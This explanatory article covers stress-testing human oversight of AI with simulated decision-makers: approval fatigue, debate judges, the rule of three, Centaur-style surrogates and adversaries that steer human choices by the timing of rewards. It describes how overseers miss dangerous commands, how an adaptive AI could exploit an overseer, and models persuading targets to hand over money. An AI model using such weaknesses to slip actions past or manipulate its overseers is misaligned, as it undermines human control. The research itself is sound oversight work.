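# Stress-Testing Human Oversight of AI with Simulated Human Decision-Makers

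## What is a simulated overseer, and why not simply test real people?

A simulated overseer is a computer model that stands in for a person who supervises an AI system. Researchers fit the model to records of how people rate, judge or approve what AI systems produce. They then run it through far more situations than they could test with any group of people, looking for those in which supervision fails. The results are predictions of how people would behave, so the researchers still have to check them with real people.

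In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person rates, judges, approves or can stop what an AI system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to several older fields. Aviation contributed the operator who steps in to prevent harm, work on autonomous weapons contributed the person who authorises a consequential action, and machine learning contributed the person whose responses become training data. The person in this role is called the overseer. The oversight protocol is the set of rules that determines what the overseer sees, when the system asks for their input, and what their answer changes.

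### Rater, judge, approver

A rater scores an AI system's outputs. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe might see two replies side by side and click the better one. One click has little effect, but developers collect many of them, use them to train a network called a reward model, and then train the next system to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A rater's habits can therefore influence later systems, including ones the rater never uses.

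A judge decides between arguments. A homeowner with a damp wall might have one AI system argue for a new drain and another for better ventilation, then read both cases and choose. In the formal version, which researchers call debate, two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question that the judge could not settle alone. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people, on ten scientific and technological topics that the public knows little about. Roughly half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Among single judges who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among judges who heard from one AI adviser, which argued for one answer whether or not it was true, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

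An approver permits or refuses an AI's actions, as when a programmer's coding agent pauses before running a command and waits for a click. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026, when an automated check took over on most plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The approver now makes fewer decisions, and the remaining ones tend to matter more.

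The point at which a person reviews an agent's work limits which errors they can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot spot a wrong detail in one of the commands that carry it out. If the agent asks only after doing something irreversible, the person is merely being notified of the action and cannot prevent it.

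### How overseers go wrong

Limited attention affects every role, and raters rarely weigh everything in front of them. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point to biases that psychologists have documented for decades. Adding an irrelevant third option shifts people's preference between the other two, seeing a number pulls their later estimates towards it, and they stop searching once an answer seems good enough. The paper argues that the same biases distort the ratings developers use to train production systems.

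Over-reliance on advice means accepting a recommendation because a system made it. In the experiments of Carro and colleagues, a single adviser raised judges' confidence without changing their accuracy. An earlier debate experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), tallies, case by case, why judges reached wrong verdicts. Some went along with a wrong adviser who had no plausible evidence. Others misread the exchange or missed the key passage. But most of the wrong verdicts in debates occurred because the debater on the correct side had chosen poor quotations. More vigilance would not have given those judges the evidence they needed, so some of what looks like human error is a fault of the protocol.

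Fatigue is a particular problem for people who approve an AI's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click through many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so Anthropic also tested attention directly. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They were working in a test environment and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making a case for its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. People guarding their own files might do better, but they would have to do much better for the prompt to count as a safeguard.

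The remaining error is harder to see because it looks sensible each time. When an approver allows a slightly risky command and nothing bad happens, that is real evidence that the risk was small, so the approver becomes a little less cautious. After fifty such episodes, the approver has learned from accurate feedback to allow the kind of command that does harm one time in a hundred.

### The overseer as a learner

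Each outcome an overseer sees changes how they handle the next case. Suppose a reviewer sees twenty false alarms and then dismisses a twenty-first warning that is real. A new reviewer who saw only that last warning might well catch it. A test that presents each warning in isolation would therefore miss the problem, because the earlier false alarms cause it. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, though tiredness alone could explain that drop.

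If each of twenty cases can turn out well or badly, there are 2^20 possible sequences of outcomes, just over a million, and a protocol might be sound under nearly all of them.

The AI system may be learning too. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. A tired overseer approves whatever reads fluently, developers count the approvals as successes, and training then favours confident, easily skimmed summaries that make the next overseer even less careful. An overseer's weakness could therefore grow after someone first notices it.

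### The method in four steps

1. Researchers collect human decisions. People work through the protocol, or a laboratory version of it, and the researchers record in order what each person saw, what they answered and what feedback followed.
2. They fit a surrogate, meaning any computer model that stands in for a human decision-maker in a test. The fitting adjusts the model until it predicts people's choices well. If its choices change with the feedback it receives, as a person's do, it is a learner model. How closely it matches the people it stands for is its fidelity.
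3. They search it for failures. A search procedure, the adversary, varies whatever the protocol leaves open, such as the order of cases or the timing of feedback, and keeps the variations that make the surrogate err more often.
4. They confirm the result on people. New participants go through the condition that the search picked out, others go through an ordinary one, and the researchers compare error rates. If the effect shows up in people as well, it has transferred.

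Designers can then change the protocol before anyone depends on it. The first experiments of this kind, published in 2020, used simple laboratory choice tasks rather than AI oversight tasks.

An ordinary safety test examines what the AI system does and treats the human reviewer, if there is one, as a fixed safeguard. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents in companies, treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption, and reports on the person and the agent together. The four-step method goes further by looking for the conditions under which that success rate collapses.

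It also differs from usability testing, which measures whether people can use an interface quickly and without annoyance. An approval button can be quick and easy to use even if nobody reads what they approve. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says an oversight test should instead measure whether people detect the fault, how well they intervene, how long it takes, the mental load, and whether things recover afterwards. The two aims can conflict, as Mitchell and colleagues note that early evidence suggests users may dislike designs that reduce over-reliance.

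### Why direct testing runs out

Researchers can test oversight without a simulated overseer by planting known errors in front of real overseers and counting how many they catch. This works for finding large faults in oversight. For example, a few dozen people would have been enough to show Anthropic that most testers miss a dangerous command. Testing real people becomes difficult when a protocol is supposed to be good and someone wants to verify that failures are rare.

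Suppose an overseer fails on a given kind of case with probability p. The chance of n independent reviews without a single failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use this "rule of three" when reporting new keyhole operations with no serious complications. They applied it to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

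Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 reviews without a failure, and that covers only one condition. A modest approval protocol might have four ways of displaying a command, five session lengths and three false-alarm rates, which makes sixty conditions.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean reviews, one condition | Clean reviews, sixty conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 18,000 |
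| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 180,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,800,000 |

These numbers are optimistic. A review counts only if there was something to catch, so each one needs a planted fault. The reviews must also be independent, which is not the case when one person does several, because catching a planted error or hearing that they missed one changes how they review afterwards. Anthropic planted a single command per tester. With that design, 3,000 reviews would require 3,000 people for each condition, nearly three times as many as Anthropic's vendor recruited for the whole study. None of those reviews can fail, either. A protocol with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, would get through 3,000 reviews without a failure only about 22% of the time.

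An automated reviewer is much easier to test than a person, who remembers earlier tests. In one evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, an outside company was able to run 72 attack scenarios against AI agents ten times each because a program can start afresh on every run. Researchers can likewise reset a simulated human overseer, give it a different history and run it a million times overnight.

### What simulation cannot supply

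Three million clean reviews by a surrogate put a very tight bound on the surrogate's failure rate, but they aren't evidence about people. Whether the bound also holds for human overseers depends on how closely the surrogate matches them, and only human data can establish that. Researchers can use simulation to choose which few of the sixty conditions, or of the million histories, to test with the 3,000 people, but not as a substitute for testing them.

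The debate experiments show how misleading a convenient stand-in for people can be. Carro and colleagues also used language models as judges. Without any prompting about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% correct before the debate to 78.9% after it, while people improved by sixteen points. The aim was to learn whether models could serve as judges, not whether they could imitate people, so this doesn't test a fitted surrogate. But anyone who had tried debate only on that model would have wrongly expected it to make people less accurate.

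Tests on people also differ from real oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, describes the existing experiments as mostly artificial checking tasks with indirect measures of success. A simulated overseer fitted to data from such experiments reflects the same artificial conditions.

### The UK AI Security Institute's agenda

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants research on these problems. Its August 2025 research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, opens with what it calls systematic human error. In this setting, a model knows more about the task than the people rating its outputs, and their ratings go into its training. The outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory establish, even if nobody can see it at the time. Random errors would largely cancel out over many ratings, but systematic ones push the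 model in a consistent direction. The institute lists idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error. It treats the remedy as a problem of mechanism design, which means choosing rules under which fallible people still produce a good training signal, for instance by weighting ratings by confidence or pooling several raters.

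UK AISI's agenda also covers approvers, under the heading of human auditing. When nearly all of an AI's actions are fine, an auditor will struggle to stay attentive enough to catch the rare bad one. UK AISI asks for trials with people to measure and reduce this effect.

One item comes very close to the method described here. Protocols for supervising systems more capable than their overseers depend on stability, meaning that a small change in the input should not drastically change the verdict. The institute concedes that it may be impossible to prove that its algorithms have this property. It proposes testing the effects of small perturbations on human subjects, and lists this among new questions on which it knew of no prior work. The later debate study by Carro and colleagues leaves the question open because its debaters argued fixed, assigned statements and, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge,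 its results describe the average case, not the worst case. Finding the worst case requires trying a very large number of small changes, which is impractical with human subjects at 3,000 people per condition.

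## How is a model of a human decision-maker built?

A surrogate uses what a person has seen and done so far to assign a probability to each thing they might do next. Researchers build surrogates in four main ways, which differ in how much of the model they specify by hand rather than learn from data.

| Type of surrogate | What goes in | What researchers fit | Human data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
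| Small cognitive model | Past choices and their outcomes | Two to five numbers | A few dozen people, sometimes a single one |
| Recurrent network | Past choices and outcomes, in order | Typically hundreds of connection weights | Many people doing the same task |
| Foundation model of cognition | A written transcript of the session, with its instructions | An add-on to a large language model | Millions of choices from many experiments, then little or none for a new task |
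| LLM-simulated human | A written description of the person and the case | Nothing, or a few numbers placed in the prompt | None to run it, some to check it |

### Small cognitive models

A small cognitive model is a short set of equations with a few adjustable numbers. For learning from feedback, a common choice is Q-learning, whose simplest form psychologists know as the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Imagine a reviewer who either checks a case by hand (option A) or waves it through (option B). A check that turns up a fault counts as a reward of 1, and a check that finds nothing counts as 0. The model keeps a running value Q for each option and, after each choice, moves the chosen option's value part of the way towards the reward r:

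Q(chosen) ← Q(chosen) + α × (r − Q(chosen))

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. A second equation, the softmax, turns the two values into probabilities:

P(A) = exp(β × Q(A)) / [exp(β × Q(A)) + exp(β × Q(B))]

The inverse temperature β sets how closely the reviewer's choices follow the values. At β = 0 the reviewer is equally likely to choose either option, and at a very high β they nearly always choose the one with the higher value.

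With α = 0.3, β = 3 and starting values of 0, the two options are equally likely at first, so P(A) = 0.5. The reviewer checks the first case and finds a fault, which raises Q(A) to 0.3 and P(A) to 1/(1 + e^−0.9) = 0.71. They check the second case and find nothing, so Q(A) drops to 0.3 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.21 and P(A) to 0.65. They approve the third case without checking it, a choice with probability 1 − 0.65 = 0.35. The likelihood of the sequence A, A, B is therefore 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.35 = 0.12.

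Fitting means trying other values of α and β and keeping those that make the person's actual choices more likely.

| α | β | P(A) at the second choice | P(B) at the third choice | Likelihood of A, A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.124 |
| any | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.140 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.203 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

The original parameters fit very slightly worse than coin-flipping. A higher learning rate fits better because a fast learner would have been strongly inclined to check again after the first success and would have lost most of that inclination after the second case. The likelihood approaches its maximum of 0.25 when α is 1 and β is very large, which describes someone who remembers only the last outcome and acts on it without hesitation. Three choices are too few to justify that description, and with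 a hundred choices such an extreme model would usually fit badly because it assigns almost no probability to the small inconsistencies that real people show.

These models need little data. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) fitted one to 25 people and tested it on six others. The paper fitted the starting value as well as α and β, and dropped two other parameters from an earlier version because too many can make predictions worse.

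A small model misses whatever its equations leave out. The Q-learner above never gets tired, and it cannot tell a dangerous command from a harmless one. Researchers can add a term for fatigue or for the content of the command, but they have to think of it first. (Models of trust in an AI adviser often work in a similar way, with trust as the running value.)

### Recurrent networks fitted to choices

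A recurrent neural network learns its updating rule from data. After each trial, it combines the latest choice and outcome with its hidden state, a list of numbers carried from one trial to the next, to compute a new hidden state. It then converts that state into probabilities for the next choice. The Q-learner's two Q-values serve the same purpose as the hidden state, but a researcher decided in advance what they mean and how they change, whereas training determines both in a recurrent network. The network can therefore learn patterns that no researcher specified, such as switching options after two disappointing outcomes in a row.

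Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss, the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the actions people took:

L(θ) = − Σ_i Σ_t log p_θ(a_i,t | everything person i saw and did before trial t)

Here a_i,t is what person i did on trial t. For the reviewer's three choices the terms are 0.69, 0.34 and 1.06, which add up to 2.09. Since e^−2.09 is 0.12, this total is the same likelihood as before on a different scale, and lowering the loss raises the likelihood. Researchers usually divide the total by the number of choices to get an average loss per choice. Guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.69 per choice, and a lower loss means better prediction.

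A flexible network can reach a very low loss by memorising the choices of the people it trained on. Researchers guard against this with cross-validation. They might split participants into ten groups, train on nine, measure the loss on the tenth, and repeat until each group has been the test group. They then choose the network size and length of training that give the lowest loss on people the network hasn't seen. Splitting by person matters because choices by the same person resemble each other, so the measured loss would be too low if one person's choices were in both the training and test data.

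The networks chosen by such comparisons are often tiny. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) first used the four-step method. Its best network for human choices between two options had ten cells, the units that make up the hidden state. The best network had eight cells for a task in which people respond to one signal and hold back at another, and three for a repeated investment game. In a plain recurrent network, ten cells have 100 connections among themselves and a hundred cells have 10,000, so a larger network has many more ways to memorise noise. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a network on artificial choices generated by a Q-learner. It did best after 46,700 training steps, compared with 1,100 for the network trained on people in the same task, probably because human data are noisy and scarce, so longer training soon stops helping.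 Small networks also run quickly, which is useful when an adversary needs millions of simulated sessions.

A drawback of a recurrent network is that it models only one task. If it was trained on button presses and points, it can't predict how rewording the instructions would change people's choices. It is also unreliable on sequences unlike those in its training data, and an adversary deliberately looks for such sequences.

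### Centaur, a foundation model of cognition

A foundation model of cognition is a single model meant to cover many tasks. The best-known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues built from a large language model (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text. Each document contains the instructions, followed by everything one participant saw and chose and the feedback they received. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices in experiments that include gambling tasks, memory tests, category learning and planning games.

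Centaur is built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Binz and colleagues left those parameters unchanged and trained small add-on matrices, called low-rank adapters, beside them. Where the original model multiplies an input X by a large weight matrix W, the modified one computes XW + αXL₁L₂, where α is here a scaling factor. L₁ and L₂ are long, thin matrices that share a dimension of only 8. For a square W with 8,192 rows, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 67 million. The adapters amount to 0.15% of the model's size, and training took about five days on one graphics processor. Training used the loss given above, counted only at the words that record a human choice, so learning to write instructions would not lower it.

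Binz and colleagues mainly tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of training. They then tested it on a familiar planning task with a new cover story (magic carpets instead of spaceships), a gambling task with three options where the closest training task had two, and logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of Psych-101. The table gives the average loss per response.

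| Test | Centaur | Llama without the adapters | Small cognitive models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New people, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available | not comparable |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the known experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. A loss of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, against 57% for the cognitive models. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), which tests smaller models of this kind on 18 newer experiments, converts losses to a scale of (ln k − loss)/ln k, where k is the number of options, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. On that scale Centaur scores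 0.26 with the new cover story and 0.62 with the third option, while the cognitive models score 0.12 and 0.11. Part of the remaining gap to 1 is noise in human behaviour that no model could predict.

The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants, but Namazova and colleagues point out that researchers normally fit such models to each person separately and test them on that person's later choices. A designer who has no data yet on a new oversight protocol can't fit models to individuals either. Centaur is attractive because the designer could describe the protocol in words and run the model immediately, but this works only if Centaur makes proper use of the description.

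### Does Centaur use the instructions?

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, key presses and points. Centaur still predicted people better than the cognitive models did in all four tasks. The result was the same when they replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time. Even with only the sequence of key presses left, Centaur beat the cognitive models in two of the four tasks.

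Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the record, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. In a preprint, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu similarly attribute much of Centaur's advantage to sequential patterns in past choices.

The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions than in any of the altered conditions, so it does use the instructions to some extent. The order to output J is also an odd test for a model built to predict someone else's choices. The rest of the transcript showed a real participant pressing both keys, so a sensible observer would conclude that the participant was ignoring the order. A better test would also give the new instructions to people and check whether Centaur's predictions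 change in the same way as their behaviour.

The nearest thing to a reply is an independent team's paper, *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026). The team ran Centaur on nine studies in which programmers had predicted what a piece of code would output, rated its readability or looked for errors. Centaur matched the programmers' answers more closely than plain Llama did. When the team removed parts of the input, Centaur depended less than Llama on earlier answers and gained more from information about the task. This may be because the tasks differ. In a gambling task, a person's last few choices help a lot in predicting the next one, but a programmer's answer about one snippet is little help in predicting their answer about another. Reviewing an AI agent's commands is closer to reading code than to gambling, so the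 results are encouraging for simulating approvers. However, the team compared Centaur only with Llama, so the study doesn't show whether a simpler model would have done as well.

A surrogate that makes too little use of instructions would make a stress test falsely reassuring. If a designer rewrites a warning and the surrogate behaves as before, either the wording doesn't matter to people or the surrogate isn't sensitive enough to it.

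### Predicting a person and acting like one

All the losses above measure how well a model predicts one choice at a time, given the person's real history up to that point. A stress test has no real history, so the surrogate has to base each choice on its own earlier choices and their outcomes. A model that predicts single choices well can still do this badly.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gambling task in which one of two options pays more often until, without warning, the odds reverse. Suppose a participant picks the first option 55 times, notices the change, and then picks the second 45 times. A model that ignores rewards and repeats the last choice with 99% probability has an average loss of about 0.06 on this person, because it is wrong only once. If the model generated the choices itself, it would keep picking the same option long after the reversal.

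The same mistake is easy to make with approvers, because they accept most of the prompts they see. If they approve 95% of them, a surrogate that gave every prompt a 95% chance of approval would have an average loss of only 0.20, but would be useless for finding out which dangerous commands people miss.

When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own in the reversal task, it adapted weakly, and in some runs never switched. Plain Llama, which had predicted choices less well, produced a more lifelike reversal. The benchmark was a set of artificial choices from a Q-learner with fixed parameters, so the result shows a failure to learn from reward but doesn't measure how much Centaur differs from people.

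Namazova and colleagues' second test did use human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they know that they have six choices left than when they have only one. Centaur didn't reproduce this difference, although the task was in its training data. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task, with Centaur earning 54.1 points on average and people 52.8, and both showing similar levels of deliberate exploration. They compared total points and a fitted exploration parameter, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur and people chose the better option as the trials went on. A surrogate can match people's average score without matching how their choices change from trial to trial, and an adversary that manipulates the order of events depends on those changes.

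The third test was a card-sorting task from outside Centaur's training data, in which the sorting rule changes without notice. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by losing track of correct ones. A model designed for the task was better than Centaur at predicting people's choices and at acting like people.

### Does Centaur explain anything?

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it contains no proposal about how memory, attention or learning work. The paper adds that the same training would probably fit any data with enough regularity, including data that didn't come from humans. Binz and colleagues did check that Centaur isn't equally good at predicting everything. In a set of economic games, it predicted human moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's moves with 35%, much as human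 participants had. This shows what Centaur learned from Psych-101, but it doesn't rule out that training on another dataset would have produced an equally good model of something else.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves implausibly under simple experimental changes. Critics quoted in a *Science* news story (O'Grady, 2025) point out that it can recall far more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times. Many oversight failures come from limited memory and attention. A simulated overseer without those limits would tend not to reproduce those failures, making an oversight protocol look safer than it is.

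Despite their criticisms, Namazova and colleagues don't think a simulator has to explain anything to be useful. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold, and chemists still find it useful. A simulator could likewise reveal a weakness in an oversight protocol without explaining it. The weakness is easier to fix if someone knows its cause, though, since a tired reviewer needs a different remedy from one who has learned to expect false alarms.

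Binz and colleagues show in a small case study that Centaur can help researchers search for the causes of people's choices. Participants chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. This hypothesis, written as equations, predicted choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted and noticed that people sometimes sided with a reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted average of the two rules, and the resulting model fitted as well as Centaur while remaining readable.

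### Language models in the role of a person

An LLM-simulated human is a large language model prompted or trained to answer as a person would. The usual method is a persona prompt, which describes someone ("a careful accountant in her fifties who distrusts computers") and asks the model to respond as them. This requires no parameter fitting, and the model can handle any case that can be described in words. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a persona captures tone and preferences better than it captures how someone changes their mind. A model told to be a judge may sound like one without weighing evidence as a judge would, and language models can overestimate how rational people are.

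They propose putting a cognitive equation in the prompt. One of theirs is a rule by the economist David Grether, which generalises Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. With two possibilities, guilty and innocent, it reads:

odds after the evidence = (odds before)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

Strength here means how many times more likely the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if they are innocent, and α and β are new parameters, unrelated to those of the Q-learner. When both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the evidence has a strength of 3. Bayes' rule gives odds of 0.75, or 43%. A person with α = 0.5 and β = 1 gives too little weight to the starting odds and ends up at 1.5, or 60%. Someone with α = 1 and β = 2 overreacts to the evidence and reaches 2.25, or 69%.

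To compare the two kinds of prompt, Cheng and colleagues used records of 56,623 cases from 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They had a language model rate the strength of the evidence in each case, then fitted α, β and a conviction threshold to each session's verdicts. They then asked seven language models for verdicts in ten randomly chosen sessions, once with the equation and its fitted values and once with a persona that described the same tendencies in words. Five stronger models matched the real verdicts more often with the equation than with the persona, by 4.7 to 9.1 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 improved the most, from 71.1% with the persona to 80.2% with the equation.

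Two Llama models did worse with the equation, by 1.8 and 2.1 points, though the second difference is within the margin of error. The larger Llama model matched 79.6% of verdicts with only a persona, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4 matched with the equation, so the choice of language model mattered as much as the choice of prompt.

The test also favoured the equation, because its three values were fitted to the same verdicts that were then used to test the models. Three values are too few to encode each verdict in a session of about 127 cases, but they can reflect how severe the court was that day. The personas used the same fit much more coarsely, through four descriptions, one for each combination of high or low α and β. Fitting the values on half of a session's cases and testing on the other half would be fairer.

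A model may not fully follow even a good equation. Cheng and colleagues told models to follow Bayes' rule, under which the order of the evidence shouldn't matter, but the order still affected the models' verdicts. Small models followed the equations poorly, so the team trained three of them with rewards for reaching the belief that the formula prescribes. The training cut their average distance from the formula's answer by 26.5% on parameter values outside the training range, but this doesn't show that the formula describes people.

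Another approach combines the language model with a learning procedure. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, compared people and language models at rock, paper, scissors against seven computer opponents with hidden strategies. Their agent logs the game, writes down guesses about the opponent's strategy, and scores each guess by how well it predicts the next move. It updates the scores using the Q-learning rule described above, with the same learning rate of 0.3. The 218 human players won about 58 to 67% of rounds against the opponents with simple strategies and did no better than chance against the hardest. The agent showed a similar pattern of successes and failures, and its win rates were much closer to people's than those of the language model alone, GPT-4o.

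One exception was an opponent that copied the player's previous move. People beat it easily, but the agent did worse than chance. When Cross and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3, the agent beat the copier but struggled against other simple opponents. A researcher who used either version as a surrogate would find weaknesses in the language model that people don't share.

### Why an average person may resemble nobody

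The planning task with the magic carpets and spaceships shows how much people can differ. Each first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and the reward depends on the place. Some people repeat whatever first choice preceded a reward. Others consider whether a rare route led them to the reward and, if so, switch to the other first choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes the human error profile in this task as the full range between those two strategies. Binz and colleagues found that people cluster towards both ends, with fewer in between, so a model with one set of parameters for everyone would fall in the middle and describe few people well.

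In oversight, modeling only the average approver can hide serious failures. Suppose half of all approvers read every command and catch 95% of the dangerous ones, while the other half barely look and catch 5%. The average approver catches 50%. If an AI agent attempts five dangerous commands in a session, a surrogate built on the average lets all five through about 3% of the time (0.5^5). With the actual mix of approvers, all five get through in about 39% of sessions, because the careless half miss nearly everything.

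Researchers can fit a separate model to each person, but short records lead to absurd estimates, as with the reviewer's three choices. They usually fit a hierarchical model instead, which treats each person's parameters as draws from a shared distribution and estimates the distribution and the individual parameters together. The fewer recorded choices a person has, the more their estimate depends on the group's data. To simulate a new group of overseers, researchers draw new parameters from the estimated distribution.

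Recurrent networks and Centaur handle differences between people another way, by inferring from a person's first choices what kind of person they are. When Binz and colleagues ran Centaur by itself on the planning task, its strategies varied between runs about as much as strategies varied between human participants. Psych-101 mostly lacks information about age, personality or income, and its participants come largely from Western, educated and wealthy populations, so Centaur has little basis for simulating a particular profession or culture.

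A different limitation of the Old Bailey parameters is that each set of values blends the views of many people, because juries gave the verdicts there. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless describe the parameters as the judge's.

Varying the simulated people can change the result of a safety test. Cheng and colleagues also ran two games in which one language model tries to get another to hand over money or say a particular word. Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk when its target followed Bayes' rule, but it often succeeded against other kinds of targets, especially those following Grether's rule.

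## Do weaknesses found in a model of human learning appear in real people?

They do in simple laboratory games. Dezfouli and colleagues searched recurrent networks for weaknesses in three such games, then tested what they found on 660 new participants. In all three games, people's behaviour shifted in the direction the network had predicted. In the only game for which the paper gives numbers for both the predicted and the observed shift, the observed shift was about three quarters of the predicted size.

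### Training an adversary on a frozen model

Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to ordinary sessions of a game, then froze its connection weights. A frozen network still learns during a session, because its hidden state changes after every choice and outcome, but the rule for updating that state is fixed. If the weights had kept changing during the search, the network could have drifted away from the human behaviour it was supposed to imitate.

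They then trained a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high scores. The adversary's actions were settings of the game, such as which choices would earn a reward on the next trial. In the two-option game, it scored a point whenever the frozen network made the choice the researchers were aiming for. Training maximised the adversary's total score for the whole session, so it could give up points early if that led to more later.

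This takes a lot of practice. For the two-option game, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of training settings, tested each at nine stages of training, and ran 2,000 simulated sessions per test. Picking the best version therefore took 324,000 sessions of 100 choices each, on top of the training. No research budget would cover that many human sessions. With the frozen network, the researchers needed only records of people playing the ordinary game.

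Every adversary was also constrained, because an unconstrained search would find an obvious strategy, such as always rewarding the option it was steering people toward. In the two-option game, the adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each option over the 100 trials, so it could create a preference only through the timing of the rewards. A stress test of an approval protocol could similarly fix the number of dangerous commands and false alarms in a session and vary only when they occur.

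A closed-loop adversary receives the frozen network's hidden state, which summarises the session so far. When a real participant plays, the network stops making choices. Instead, it uses each of the person's choices to update its hidden state and passes that state to the adversary, which sets up the next trial. An open-loop adversary gets no information about the person.

An open-loop adversary can reveal a flaw in a fixed oversight protocol, such as showing every overseer the cases in a bad order. A closed-loop adversary is closer to an AI system that adapts to an individual overseer.

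### Two options with equal rewards

In the first game, participants repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant the choice had earned one cent, and a sad face meant it had earned nothing. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares, if any, would pay, but participants saw only the result for the square they picked. The adversary's goal was to make them choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

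Dezfouli and colleagues first tested the procedure without people. They fitted a network to 1,000 Q-learners and trained a closed-loop adversary on that network. The network chose the target 73.8% of the time, and the Q-learners themselves chose it 73.4% of the time against the same adversary, so the adversary worked almost as well on the learners as on the network.

For the human version, the researchers fitted the network to existing data from 484 people, then recruited 157 others through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These participants chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% for the network. If the adversary had no effect, the expected figure would be about 50%, because both squares carried the same number of rewards.

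The transfer ratio compares the two effects. It is the effect measured in people divided by the effect predicted by the surrogate, with both measured from the baseline:

transfer ratio = (70 − 50) / (76.4 − 50) = 20 / 26.4 = 0.76

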